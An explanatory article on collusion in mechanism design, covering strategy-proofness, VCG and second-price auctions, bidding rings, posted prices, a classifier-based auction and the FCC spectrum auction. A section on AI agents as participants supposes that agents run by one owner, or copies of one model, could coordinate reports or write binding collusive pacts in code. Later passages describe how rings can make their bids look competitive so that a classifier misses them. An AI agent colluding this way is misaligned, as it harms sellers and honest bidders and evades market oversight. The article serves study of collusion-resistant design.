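# Collusion Among Many AI Agents in Mechanisms That No Single Agent Can Manipulate

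## Honest reporting, coalitions and AI agents as participants

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for a group whose members know things the rule-maker does not. An auctioneer does not know what the bidders would pay, and a city council does not know how much residents want a bridge. Both have to ask, and the people they ask may do better by lying. Since the 1960s economists have found a number of rules under which no participant, acting alone, can gain by lying. Most of these rules do not guarantee the same for groups. Bidders who agree on their bids beforehand, or voters who trade support, can often still do better than they would by being honest, and the seller or the other voters may be worse off as a result. The participants can now include AI agents, which organisations use to negotiate and transact for them, and one owner can run many such agents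 at once.

### Mechanisms and strategy-proofness

A mechanism is a fixed rule that turns participants' reports, such as bids, votes or rankings, into an outcome and sometimes payments. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* writes a mechanism as a function f, which uses everyone's reports to pick one alternative from a set A, together with a payment pᵢ for each participant i, which also depends on everyone's reports. If alternative a is chosen, a participant who values it at vᵢ(a) ends up with vᵢ(a) − pᵢ. An ordinary vote has no payments, so only the voter's ranking of the alternatives matters.

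Write tᵢ for participant i's honest report, rᵢ for any other report i might send, and r₋ᵢ for the list of everyone else's reports. Let uᵢ be i's payoff, judged by i's true preferences. The mechanism is strategy-proof if

uᵢ(tᵢ, r₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ)

for every participant i, every tᵢ and rᵢ, and every possible r₋ᵢ.

Because the same r₋ᵢ appears on both sides, the definition compares honesty with a lie while everyone else's reports stay fixed. Those reports need not be honest or secret. The dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design* defines a strategy-proof mechanism as one in which truth-telling is optimal even for an agent who already knows what the others have reported. A bidder who steals the list of rival bids therefore gains nothing from it, but strategy-proofness does not rule out that a bidder who can change those bids may gain a great deal.

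### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

It is hard to protect a vote against even one liar. Nisan gives the example of a voter who ranks a first, b second and c third, but votes for b because she knows that a has no chance. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that every non-trivial voting system in which chance plays no role is open to this kind of manipulation, and Mark Satterthwaite proved the same for voting rules in 1975. By their theorem, if voters may submit any ranking, there are at least three alternatives, and each alternative wins under some set of ballots, then the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

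Nisan derives the theorem from Kenneth Arrow's earlier result about collective rankings. A strategy-proof rule with no dictator could be used to rank a against b for the whole group, by moving both to the top of every ballot and seeing which one the rule picks. Doing this for every pair would produce a collective ranking that respects unanimous opinion and ranks a against b using only the voters' opinions of a and b. Arrow had shown that only a dictatorship can do this when there are three or more alternatives, so in that case no strategy-proof rule without a dictator exists. Adding randomness helps only a little. According to *Mechanism Design*, Gibbard later showed that a randomised rule is strategy-proof only if it is a lottery over rules in which a single voter matters and rules in which only two candidates can win.

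The theorem assumes that voters may rank the alternatives in any order, but in many real decisions their preferences are more restricted. Suppose the alternatives lie on a line, as tax rates do, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. These preferences are called "single-peaked", and choosing the median favourite is strategy-proof. *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2017) describes voting by quota, which can be used to elect members of a club or committee. Each voter approves some candidates, and every candidate with at least q approvals is elected. If whether a voter considers a candidate good or bad does not depend on who else is elected, no ballot is better for that voter than approving exactly the good candidates.

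### Payments and the VCG mechanism

Money is the other way out. It gives participants a common scale on which to say how much they prefer one alternative to another, and it lets the mechanism charge them for their influence. The most general construction is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, or VCG mechanism. Let W₋ᵢ(a) be the total value that everyone except i reports for alternative a. The mechanism picks the alternative a\* with the highest total reported value and charges participant i

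pᵢ = hᵢ(v₋ᵢ) − W₋ᵢ(a\*)

where hᵢ can be any function of the other participants' reports, v₋ᵢ, so long as i's own report does not enter it.

The mechanism is strategy-proof because of how it sets participant i's payoff, which is vᵢ(a\*) + W₋ᵢ(a\*) − hᵢ(v₋ᵢ). The last term does not depend on i's report. The first two terms add up to i's true value plus everyone else's reported value. The mechanism maximises this sum when i reports honestly, so lying cannot increase i's payoff.

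The usual choice for hᵢ, due to Edward Clarke, is the largest value of W₋ᵢ(b) over all alternatives b, which is the highest total the others could have reached without i. The payment then equals the loss that i's presence causes the others, and is zero if i's presence does not change the outcome. For a single item on sale, this gives the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

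*Mechanism Design* remarks in passing that an agent cannot affect the hᵢ term except by colluding with the others. This is a large exception, because each participant's charge depends entirely on the outcome and on what the others report, so a participant can benefit from colluding with one of them.

### Coalitions

A coalition is a set of participants who choose their reports jointly. Let t be a full list of honest reports and let r be a list that differs from t only in the entries of the coalition's members. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2010), in *Group strategy-proof social choice functions with binary ranges and arbitrary domains*, distinguish several degrees of protection, of which two matter most:

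- A mechanism is weakly group strategy-proof if no coalition can find an r with uᵢ(r) > uᵢ(t) for every member i. Nobody can arrange a lie from which all the liars gain.
- A mechanism is strongly group strategy-proof if no coalition can find an r with uᵢ(r) ≥ uᵢ(t) for every member and a strict gain for at least one. This also rules out lies in which some members merely help at no cost to themselves.

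Strong protection implies weak protection, and weak protection implies strategy-proofness, since a coalition may have one member. The reverse implications fail. To see why, take a coalition of participants 1 and 2, keep the outsiders fixed, and split participant 1's gain from the joint lie into two parts:

u₁(r₁, r₂) − u₁(t₁, t₂) = [u₁(t₁, r₂) − u₁(t₁, t₂)] + [u₁(r₁, r₂) − u₁(t₁, r₂)]

The second bracket is the effect of participant 1's own lie, which must be zero or negative under strategy-proofness. The first bracket is the effect of participant 2's lie on participant 1. Strategy-proofness doesn't limit this effect, because it only restricts what participants can gain from their own reports. If each member gains more from its partner's lie than it loses from its own, both are better off.

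This is easy to arrange in the VCG mechanism. Suppose two participants both face a positive charge under honest reporting, and the mechanism accepts reports of any size. Each then overstates by δ the value of a\*, the alternative that wins under honest reporting, so a\* still wins. Participant 2's exaggeration raises W₋₁(a\*) by δ, so participant 1's charge falls by δ, or to zero if it was smaller than δ. Participant 1's exaggeration lowers participant 2's charge in the same way. Both gain strictly, so the VCG mechanism is not even weakly group strategy-proof.

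Voting without money has the same weakness. Barberà and colleagues, in their 2017 survey, give an example with three voters, three candidates and a quota of two. Voter 1 likes candidates A and B and detests C; voter 2 likes B and C and detests A; voter 3 likes A and C and detests B. Each would rather elect nobody than all three. As an illustration, suppose a liked candidate is worth +1 to a voter and a detested one −3.

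| Ballots | Winners | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | A, B, C | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| All blank | nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Voters 1 and 2 back only B, voter 3 honest | B | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Voter 2 backs only B, voters 1 and 3 honest | A, B | +2 | −2 | −2 |

Under honest voting, every candidate has two supporters and all three win, which is the result nobody wants. If all three voters submit blank ballots, everyone gains. Voters 1 and 2 can do even better by themselves if voter 1 drops A and voter 2 drops C, so that only B wins, but this leaves voter 3 worse off. Voter 1 gains 3 from voter 2's lie and loses 1 from its own, for a net gain of 2.

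A rule can satisfy the weak definition of group strategy-proofness but fail the strong one when someone is indifferent. In an example from Barberà and colleagues' 2010 paper, one person decides between x and y, and the rule picks x if that person is indifferent. No coalition can manipulate this rule so that every member strictly gains, because the decider already gets the better option whenever there is one. But an indifferent decider can claim to prefer y to help a friend who does prefer it. The friend gains and the decider loses nothing, so the rule is not strongly group strategy-proof.

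In some settings, a rule that protects against manipulation by single agents also protects against groups. Basile, Rao and Rao (2024) recall in *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives* that, with finitely many agents, strategy-proofness implies weak group strategy-proofness if preferences are unrestricted or if the rule has at most three possible outcomes. The first condition offers limited reassurance, because with unrestricted preferences and three or more outcomes, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem leaves only dictatorships. *Individual versus group strategy-proofness* (2010), by the three economists behind the quota example, gives more general conditions on preferences under which every strategy-proof rule also resists manipulation by groups.

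Recent results show that strategy-proof rules resist coalitions in some settings but not in others, so each mechanism has to be examined separately. *Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints* (Chen, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed total among agents who each have an ideal share, when the limits on the shares treat everyone alike. For two to six agents, any rule that is efficient, symmetric and strategy-proof is also strongly group strategy-proof. For seven or more, Chen also assumes that an agent's report affects its own share only through the ideal share it names, and whether the result holds without this assumption is an open question. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026) studies rules that combine individual intervals into a collective one. With an odd number of agents, median rules are efficient, treat everyone alike and are strategy-proof, but no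 rule that is efficient and treats everyone alike can also resist coalitions.

Checking every possible coalition in a large population is sometimes unnecessary. *Local Priority Mechanisms* (2023) shows that, for a class of rules that give each participant an individual assignment, if no single agent and no pair can manipulate the rule, no larger group can either. Worryingly, this also means that if any coalition can manipulate a rule in that class, one or two agents can too.

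### Side payments and agreements that hold

Both group definitions are based on what each member gets from the mechanism itself. If members can also make side payments, meaning transfers of money outside the mechanism, a joint lie is worthwhile whenever it raises their total payoff, since the winners can compensate the losers and keep the rest. This condition is easier to meet than the one in either definition. The indifferent decider above, for example, could charge for its lie. Even a strongly group strategy-proof mechanism can be manipulated by a coalition that uses side payments, because the strong definition only excludes lies that leave every member at least as well off before any compensation. Deals that work without payments, like the ones in the vote, are simpler to arrange and presumably leave less evidence.

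Members of a coalition may not do what they agreed. If an outside authority can force them to, the agreement is binding and only the joint gain matters. Cartels usually have no such authority, so the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by departing from it. Strategy-proofness can make this harder. In the formula above, the second bracket with its sign reversed is what participant 1 would gain by breaking the agreement and reporting honestly while the partner still lies. In a strategy-proof mechanism, this gain is never negative. So if participants use the mechanism only once, a member will keep to the agreement without enforcement only if lying leaves that member no worse off than reporting honestly.

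The pact between voters 1 and 2 fails this test. If voter 2 keeps the bargain, voter 1 gets +2 by voting honestly and only +1 by keeping it too. Voter 2 has the same incentive, and if both vote honestly, they each return to −1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The blank ballots pass the test because, when nobody else approves anyone, one voter's approval cannot meet the quota of two, so no voter gains by deviating alone. Barberà and colleagues report that with more than three voters, only quotas of one and of all voters rule out self-enforcing group deviations. They do not regard all such deals as harmful, since a deal among *all* the voters can repair a bad outcome. That defence partly applies to the blank ballots, but voter 3 would not accept it for the pact.

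Resisting a lone defector is still a fairly modest standard, because members who could plot once can plot again. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, make this point about players who can talk freely but cannot bind themselves. Two stricter standards take it into account:

- A strong Nash equilibrium is a plan from which no group of players can depart, while the rest stick to it, so that every member of the group gains.
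- A coalition-proof equilibrium has to withstand only those group departures that are themselves self-enforcing, against smaller groups of the departing members as well as against individuals.

The blank ballots meet neither. Voters 1 and 2 both like B, so they can quietly approve B together, and once they have done so neither wants to back out. More generally, Barberà and colleagues prove that under quota voting, and a wider family of median-like rules that contains it, no profitable group deviation is secure against joint defections by its own members. So whether such a rule is safe depends heavily on how freely the conspirators can keep talking and on whether anything enforces their agreement.

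### AI agents as participants

AI agents could differ from human bidders and voters in four ways. First, one owner can run many agents. Their profits then all go to that owner, so they need no side payments, and an agent whose owner wants the joint plan to succeed has no private reason to cheat on it. Second, agents with different owners may still be copies of the same underlying model. Copies that face similar situations may make matching reports without communicating, although experiments are needed to establish how often this happens. Third, messages between programs cost almost nothing, so agents avoid one of the practical limits on the size of a human cartel. Fourth, agents may be able to write an agreement in code that executes automatically. The agreement would then be binding and wouldn't need to be self-enforcing, so the pact between voters 1 and 2, which fails among people who cannot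 trust each other, would hold.

Agents already deal with one another outside the laboratory. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) describes two technical standards that make this possible. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, released in November 2024, connects an agent to outside tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, announced in April 2025, lets one agent find another, delegate work to it and negotiate with it, even when the two represent competing parties. More than 150 organisations had adopted Agent2Agent by 2026, and the paper names PayPal's agents for merchants as a live deployment in which agents negotiate and transact. The standards govern how messages travel but do not guarantee that the resulting bargain is efficient or strategy-proof, let alone resistant to coalitions, so whoever designs the particular market must provide any such protection.

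Language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses the bids or messages, also bid in test auctions, and they do not always behave as the theory of a lone bidder predicts. Albayaydh and Zhao ran a sealed-bid VCG auction thirty times with each of two models. In every trial, the item went to the bidder who valued it most. One model bid its exact value in all thirty trials. The other bid close to its value but matched it exactly in only one trial (3.3%). Thirty trials of a simple auction are limited evidence, and small misstatements that leave the winner unchanged do little harm. Strategy-proofness removes a lone bidder's incentive to misreport, but an agent may still misreport through error or habit as well as by design, so a bid that differs from the bidder's true value is weak evidence of collusion.

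Whether a coalition of agents seriously threatens a mechanism depends on the answers to four questions. How large must the coalition be before it gains anything, in absolute numbers and as a share of all participants? What does it gain, and from whom? Does each member gain directly, or do members have to pay one another? Does the agreement hold once a member notices that it would gain more by reporting honestly?

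## A second-price auction with a bidding ring

The simplest VCG mechanism is the second-price auction of a single item. A bidder acting alone can do no better than bid its true value, but two bidders who coordinate beforehand can keep a good part of the money that would otherwise go to the seller. Such groups, called bidding rings, are common. Marshall and Marx's *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* cites a US government count in which auction markets accounted for over half of the Justice Department's criminal restraint-of-trade cases between 1982 and 1988.

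### The lone bidder

Let v be a bidder's value for the item and m the highest bid from anyone else. The bidder wins if it bids more than m, and it then pays m, whatever its own bid was. Its bid therefore decides only whether it buys at the price m, and it should want to buy exactly when v is above m. There are two ways to depart from v:

- If it bids b > v, the result changes only when m lies between v and b. It then wins and pays m, which is more than the item is worth to it, and loses m − v.
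- If it bids b < v, the result changes only when m lies between b and v. It then misses an item it could have bought for m, and forgoes v − m.

In every other case the payoff is the same as under an honest bid. So no bid does better than v, and the bidder doesn't need to know or guess m to see this.

### Two bidders who agree

Suppose three bidders value a painting at 100, 80 and 50. If all bid honestly, the first bidder wins, pays 80 and gains 20. If the first two form a ring and the second stays out, the price falls to 50 and the first bidder gains 50. The ring is 30 better off, all of it taken from the seller. The third bidder loses the auction either way, and the painting still goes to the person who values it most.

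*Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions* (Graham and Marshall, 1987) points out that a ring gains only if it contains the bidders with the two highest values, so two members can be enough. A pact between the bidders at 100 and 50 would achieve nothing, because the bidder at 80 would still set the price. Adding bidders therefore helps the seller if the ring stays the same size. If K of n bidders form a ring and all n draw their values from the same distribution, the chance that the ring holds the top two values is K(K − 1)/(n(n − 1)). For a pair, this chance is one in three among three bidders and one in 45 among ten. But a ring that always contains half the bidders keeps a chance of roughly one in four however large the auction becomes.

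The second bidder gets nothing from the auction whether it bids or stays out, so it has no reason to join the ring without a side payment. No ring can make all its members strictly better off through this auction alone, because only one of them can win the painting. The second-price auction of a single item is therefore weakly group strategy-proof, but this property can offer little protection against collusion when bidders can pay each other. If the first bidder pays the second 15 of the extra 30, both are better off.

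### Cheating in second-price and first-price auctions

The first bidder still bids 100 under the agreement. If the second bidder cheats by bidding 80, it loses the auction and pushes the price back up to 80. If it bids more than 100, it wins but pays 100 for a painting worth 80 to it, a loss of 20. Neither bid earns it a profit, so even a small payment for staying out makes keeping the agreement strictly better than cheating.

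Von Ungern-Sternberg (1988), in *Cartel Stability in Sealed Bid Second Price Auctions*, showed that the second-price format greatly helps collusion even when the ring's designated winner isn't the member with the highest value. In the example, the bidder at 80 could bid 150 while the bidder at 100 stays out. The bidder at 80 would still pay only 50, and its partner would have to pay 150 to take the painting.

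In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, and the same agreement is fragile. Suppose bids are whole numbers. The first bidder has to bid about 51 to benefit from the second bidder's absence, but its partner can then bid 52 and make 28. The first bidder can prevent this by bidding 80, but that gives the whole gain back to the seller. It could also pay its partner to stay away, but the partner would want at least the 28 it could make by cheating, which leaves the first bidder at most 1 of the ring's total gain of 29. *Collusion and the Choice of Auction* (Robinson, 1985) showed more generally that cartels are stable in open ascending auctions, which work much like second-price auctions, and unstable in sealed first-price auctions.

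Experiments with people support this only partly. In *Cartel stability in experimental first-price sealed-bid and English auctions*, Hinloopen, Onderstal and Treuren (2019) put 144 students into auctions of three bidders who knew one another's values. A non-binding agreement told everyone except the bidder with the highest value to stay out. At least one of the others bid anyway in 92% of first-price auctions and 68% of ascending ones. The seller received 98% of the second-highest value in first-price auctions and 58% in ascending ones. The ascending auction was therefore worse for the seller, although most rings failed in both formats. Members who stayed out earned nothing for it, so these failures are unsurprising. Earlier experiments, which Hinloopen and colleagues review, found no systematic difference between first-price and sealed second-price auctions. In one of them, bidders could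 send each other money afterwards, and very low prices were common in both formats.

A cartel of road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino shows what can hold a first-price ring together. *Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) reports that the cartel rigged virtually every road contract in the canton from 1999 to 2005 without side payments. Its members had a written agreement of thirteen articles and met every week to assign contracts, mostly to firms with little work in hand or a short distance to travel. The other firms then submitted higher bids for show. A firm that cheated risked losing its supply of asphalt, because cartel members controlled most of the canton's mixing plants. The cartel raised prices by at least 45% on average. Robinson's result concerns a single auction with no outside punishment, so a seller who relies on a first-price format should check whether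 its bidders meet regularly and can punish one another outside the auction.

A second-price ring is vulnerable after the sale, because the winner of the painting would rather keep the whole 30 than pay its partners. In March 1985 three companies rigged a US government timber auction and agreed to divide the logs. The winner never shared them, and the head of one of the other firms became the government's main witness. Marshall and Marx argue that sellers can exploit this weakness by hiding who has registered and who has won, since partners who can't see the result can't tell whether the winner owes them anything. But hiding names can also help one bidder pose as two. Russian oil and gas lease auctions required at least two registered bidders, and many of those with exactly two ended after one bid, apparently because a single bidder had registered twice or sent an agent. An owner of many bidding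 agents benefits from anonymity in the same way and has no partners to pay.

### Choosing the bidder when values are private

So far the members have known one another's values. If they don't, the ring has to find out who should bid and how much each member should get, and its members have the same reasons to lie to the ring that bidders have to lie to a seller. Graham and Marshall solve this with a second-price auction inside the ring, run by an outsider they call the ring centre:

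1. The centre pays every member the same fixed sum in advance.
2. Each member privately reports its value to the centre.
3. The member with the highest report bids that amount in the real auction, and the others stay out or bid zero.
4. If the ring wins, the winning member pays the seller the auction price. If the second-highest report inside the ring was above that price, the winning member also pays the centre the difference.

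If ring members report 100 and 80 and an outsider bids 50, the winner pays 50 to the seller and 30 to the centre. It pays 80 in total, as it would have in an honest auction, so the proof for the lone bidder applies again and honest reports are optimal. The fixed sum that the centre pays each member doesn't depend on anyone's report, so it gives no reason to lie. The centre sets this sum to break even on average. If it collected 30 every time from a ring of two, it could pay each member 15.

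For a given reserve price (the lowest price the seller will accept), each member's expected payoff rises with the size of the ring, so the members want to include every bidder. The seller's best response is to raise the reserve as the ring grows. For example, if bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the seller has no use for the item, the best reserve against independent bidders is 0.5, however many there are. Against a ring of all ten bidders, the seller in effect faces one buyer, whose value is the highest of the ten, so the auction becomes a take-it-or-leave-it offer at the reserve price. The best reserve is then about 0.79. Wu (2025), in *Posted Price and a Knockout Auction*, similarly concludes that a seller of one item who wants to protect worst-case revenue should post a price and run the ring's internal auction itself.

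### The stamp dealers

Graham and Marshall's scheme assumes that all members are equally likely to have high values. Real dealers differ, and equal payments attract members who contribute little. *A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel* (Asker, 2010) uses the records of a ring that faced this problem. The ring, which had eleven stamp dealers, colluded at auctions, mostly in New York, for 15 to 20 years until 1997.

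Before each sale the dealers sent sealed bids to a taxi driver whom they employed as their agent. The highest bidder in this internal auction, or "knockout", won the right to the stamps, and the agent or another hired bidder usually bid for that dealer in the real auction, up to the dealer's knockout bid. The dealer therefore rarely had a chance to break the agreement in the auction room. If the ring won, the members whose knockout bids were above the final price shared part of the saving. For one lot at Sotheby's in June 1997, which the ring bought for $6,750, the result was as follows:

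| Dealer | Knockout bid | Side payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | $9,000 | pays $625.00 |
| G | $8,000 | receives $437.50 |
| B | $7,500 | receives $187.50 |
| J | $5,100 | none |

The ring worked upwards from the auction price. The first step, from $6,750 to B's bid, was $750. Dealer A kept half of it, and G and B split the other half. The next step, from B's bid to G's, was $500. A again kept half, and G took the rest. J had bid less than the auction price and so gave up nothing by staying out.

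Unlike Graham and Marshall's fixed sum, these payments rose with a member's own bid, so dealers had a reason to bid more than the stamps were worth to them. The winning knockout bid was also the ring's limit in the real auction, so that limit could be too high as well. Asker estimated the effects from lots on which two ring members were active. A typical dealer who valued a lot at $800 would bid about $877. The ring paid more than the lot was worth to it in 19% of its wins, and it captured about 72% of the gain available to a perfectly run ring. Rival bidders lost lots or paid inflated prices, and they probably suffered at least as much as the sellers. Weaker members took most of the ring's profit. Perhaps the others tolerated them because an expelled dealer could have gone to the authorities.

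The ring's members largely kept to their agreement. The ring expelled at least two members in its early years, one for not paying and one for seeming interested only in the side payments, but Asker found no record of members secretly bidding against it. The ring collapsed when an outside dealer alerted the authorities.

### Many identical items

Now suppose the seller has r identical items and each bidder wants one. In the VCG mechanism, the r highest bidders win, and each pays the highest losing bid. *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* (Kudva, Dowling and Aswani, 2025) studies a bidding ring in this auction. The ring's members act as a single agent, see all the bids, and pass money and items among themselves. The paper shows that each colluder's best bid is either its true value or zero.

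The ring's problem is how many items to win. If it wins k of them, its payoff is

(sum of its k highest values) − k × (highest losing bid among the outsiders)

and the second term falls as the ring leaves more items to outsiders. Take two items, a ring with values of 100 and 60, and outsiders with values of 50 and 10. Under honest bidding the ring wins both items at 50 each and gains 60. If the member at 60 bids zero instead, the outsider at 50 wins an item, the highest losing bid is 10, and the ring gains 90 from one item. The seller's revenue falls from 100 to 20. The lucky outsider gains 40, and the total value of the allocation drops slightly, from 160 to 150. This is the general pattern: the ring never wins more items than it would honestly, outsiders do at least as well as before, and the seller pays for it.

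Such a ring does the most harm when all its members bid zero, which has the same effect as if they hadn't taken part. Kudva and colleagues conclude that if everyone's value comes independently from the same distribution, adding as many honest bidders as there are colluders brings expected welfare (the total value that the winners place on their items) back to at least the level of the original auction without collusion. The same holds for revenue. A ring of five can therefore do no more harm than the loss of five bidders, which hardly matters among a thousand but matters a great deal among ten. A large market does not protect against a ring that grows with it. In simulations with 110 bidders and ten items, a ring of 90% of the bidders cut revenue to 49% of its honest level when values were spread evenly, and to 39% when they followed an exponential distribution, in which most values are low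 and a few are very high.

### Posted prices

All these rings work because one member's bid affects what another member pays. A seller can prevent this by fixing prices before seeing any bids. Goldberg and Hartline (2004), in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, call a mechanism t-truthful if no coalition of up to t members can raise its total payoff by lying, even with side payments. They prove that when each buyer either gets what they want or doesn't, the t-truthful mechanisms for any t of two or more are exactly those that offer each buyer a take-it-or-leave-it price that doesn't depend on anyone's bid. A seller who wants protection against pairs therefore has to use posted prices, which also protect against coalitions of every size.

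The proof uses the fact that small lies are very cheap. Let x(b) be bidder i's chance of winning with a bid of b, and suppose i's value is v. In any strategy-proof mechanism, the lie b costs i at most (b − v)(x(b) − x(v)). If no pair can profit, partner j can't gain more than this from the lie. Now divide the distance from v to b into k equal steps, and apply the same limit to each step as if i's true value lay at its start. Adding up the steps gives

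j's gain ≤ (1/k)(b − v)(x(b) − x(v)).

This holds for every k, however large, so j's gain can't be positive. By the same argument in the other direction, j can't lose either, so i's report can't affect j.

This protection requires the seller to set prices without using the bids, which limits profit. If the seller knows only that values lie between 1 and h, no posted price can guarantee more than a fraction 1/ln h of the profit from the best single price. For h = 1,000, that is about a seventh. Goldberg and Hartline therefore also design randomised mechanisms that use the bids. These mechanisms set prices from a rough summary of the bids that, with high probability, no t bidders can change. This requires a summary that any t bids barely affect, so the mechanisms suit small coalitions in large auctions.

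Buyers can use posted prices too. Hagen (2023), in *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement*, considers a buyer who wants many identical units from suppliers with rising marginal costs. If suppliers can trade money and units among themselves, the only strategy-proof way to resist collusion is to offer everyone the same fixed price per unit, apart from fixed lump sums. Different prices would allow arbitrage. A supplier offered 12 per unit could take on an extra unit and pay 11 to a supplier offered 10 to make it.

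If the suppliers can't make side payments, the buyer has more freedom. It can announce a list of prices, one for each possible number of active suppliers, start with the highest, and lower the price as suppliers drop out. Suppose the prices are 12 for three suppliers, 10 for two and 8 for one, and each supplier can make a single unit, at costs of 6, 9 and 13. The third supplier refuses 12 and leaves, and the other two sell at 10. If the third had stayed in, the others would have received 12 each, but it would have lost 1 on its own unit. The mechanism is therefore strongly group strategy-proof, but a side payment of 2 from the others would break it. Even with the fixed price, the buyer can't be sure of getting the quantity it needs, or anything at all, which is a serious drawback in practice.

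A posted price also depends on whoever runs the sale sticking to it. On a blockchain, the operator who chooses which transactions to include can join the ring. *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices* (Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick, 2024) gives the example of an item priced at $10 and a buyer who values it at $5. The buyer pays $10, the operator secretly returns $6, and both gain. But a buyer who values the item at $20 would then pretend to value it at $5 to get the same refund. Gafni and Yaish had earlier shown that if parties who trust each other completely can collude, the operator must earn nothing in any collusion-resistant mechanism with one bidder. Ferreira and colleagues show that a range of posted prices with positive revenue still resists collusion if the secret deal must itself leave no incentive to lie and must benefit both sides on average.

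### When items are scarce

Goldberg and Hartline's result requires that one bidder's acceptance doesn't affect another's chance of being served. A seller of software can guarantee this, but a seller with ten machines has to hold a lottery if more than ten bidders accept the price. Colluders can then raise their chance of winning a machine by having more of their members accept.

Suppose one item is for sale at 40. The ring's two members value it at 60 and 30, and an outsider values it at 100. If everyone acts honestly, only those who value the item above 40 accept, so the ring and the outsider each have a half chance of winning, and the ring expects to gain 10. If the second member also accepts, the ring wins two times out of three, passes the item to the member who values it at 60, and expects to gain about 13. The outsider's expected gain falls from 30 to 20. The seller gets 40 either way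 and so may not notice the collusion.

Colluders here bid too much and hurt the honest bidders, whereas in a VCG auction they bid too little and hurt the seller. This harm grows with the size of the ring. For example, with 90 colluders and 20 outsiders, half of each group might honestly accept a given price. The outsiders would then get an average of 18% of the items if everyone bid honestly, but only 10% if every colluder accepted.

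### The conditional posted-price mechanism

Kudva and colleagues try to avoid both problems with a mechanism they call C-PoP, for conditional posted price. It relies on a classifier, a program that predicts from data about the bidders which of them are colluding. With r items for sale, it works like this:

1. The classifier labels each bidder as honest or colluding.
2. The mechanism sets aside the r highest bids from the "honest" group and reads the rest, from the lowest upwards.
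3. It can now stop and choose the best price that is no lower than any bid it has read. Alternatively, it can read the next bid up, which gives it more information but commits it to a price at least that high. It stops when it expects no further improvement in welfare (or in revenue, if the seller prefers).
4. Every bidder in the "honest" group who bid more than the price gets an item.
5. The mechanism offers any remaining items to the "colluding" group at the same price, with a lottery if too many accept.

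For example, suppose there are two items and "honest" bids of 90, 70, 40 and 20. The mechanism reads 20 and 40. It might then stop and charge 45, so the bidders at 90 and 70 take both items. Or it could also read the 70 and charge 75, which leaves one item for the other group. Choosing between these options requires knowing the distribution of values.

If the labels are correct, bidding honestly is optimal for everyone, including the ring. An honest bidder who shades its bid to lower the price gets nothing, because the price never falls below a bid that the mechanism has read. One who overbids can push a rival's higher bid into the group that the mechanism reads, but this raises the price above the bidder's own value. The colluders' bids affect neither the price nor the number of items left for them. Extra lottery tickets don't help them either, because the ring already gets all the leftovers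 it wants and can pass them to the members who value them most. This last argument requires a single ring, because two rival rings in the "colluding" group would each again have a reason to overbid against the other.

A false positive by the classifier puts an honest bidder into the "colluding" group, where it must wait for leftover items and compete for them in the lottery with colluders who overbid. The bidder's best choice is still to bid honestly, but it may lose an item to someone who values that item less. A false negative puts a colluder into the "honest" group, where it gets priority and can bid low to bring down the price. If that group contains at least r + 1 truly honest bidders, the price can't fall below the (r + 1)th highest of their bids, which limits the damage.

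Under a specific model of how the colluders bid, Kudva and colleagues derive lower bounds on total welfare and on honest bidders' welfare. The penalty in both bounds grows with the number of honest bidders wrongly labeled colluders, and they conclude that a classifier should err on the side of missing colluders. This advice makes sense for welfare but is riskier for revenue, because if the classifier labels nobody a colluder and the mechanism is designed to maximize welfare, C-PoP becomes the ordinary VCG auction, and a large ring can again take much of the seller's income.

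In their simulations even a classifier that flipped a coin for each bidder did fairly well. They measured revenue, total welfare and honest bidders' welfare with 110 bidders, ten items and between 10% and 90% colluders. The table gives each mechanism's worst result on any of the three measures, as a share of the VCG result without collusion:

| Mechanism | Evenly spread values | Exponential values |
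|---|---|---|
| C-PoP with a coin flip | at least 80% | at least 57% |
| VCG | 49% | 39% |
| Posted price | 24% | 38% |

C-PoP did worse than both alternatives only when values were exponentially distributed, collusion was very widespread, and the classifier labelled bidders at random in proportion to the share of colluders. This random labelling produced many false positives.

These simulated colluders didn't try to fool the classifier. Imhof and colleagues found that the Ticino road builders matched their bids to costs so well that standard statistical tests often misclassified them as competitors. A seller who runs C-PoP repeatedly and trains the classifier on past bids would give rings a reason to make their bids look competitive too, because a colluder labeled honest moves to the front of the queue.

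## A spectrum auction in which some owners held many stations

A bidding ring has to find partners and usually has to share its profit with them. An owner who controls several bidders needs to do neither. Many owners were in this position when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, bought licences from television stations by auction in 2016 and 2017 so that it could sell their frequencies to mobile phone companies. It paid the stations $10.1 billion and collected $19.6 billion from the phone companies. The auction's rules made honest bidding the best choice for an owner with one station, but not necessarily for an owner with several.

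### The descending clock

The FCC wanted to clear the same block of frequencies across the whole country. Stations that kept their licences would have to squeeze into the remaining channels, and nearby stations can't use the same or neighbouring channels without interfering with each other. The FCC therefore had to buy enough stations for the others to fit. Milgrom and Segal (2020), in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, analyse the procedure, on which they had advised the FCC. It works like this:

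1. The FCC announces a base price, which starts at 900, and offers each station this price multiplied by the station's "broadcast volume". The volume is 17.253 × √(population reached × number of interference constraints), which made the highest opening offer $900 million.
2. The base price falls in each round. Every station still in the auction either accepts its lower offer or withdraws for good and stays on the air.
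3. After each withdrawal, software checks whether each remaining station could still fit on the air alongside all those that have withdrawn. If a station no longer fits, the FCC has to buy it, and its price freezes at the current offer.
4. The auction ends when every station has either withdrawn or frozen.

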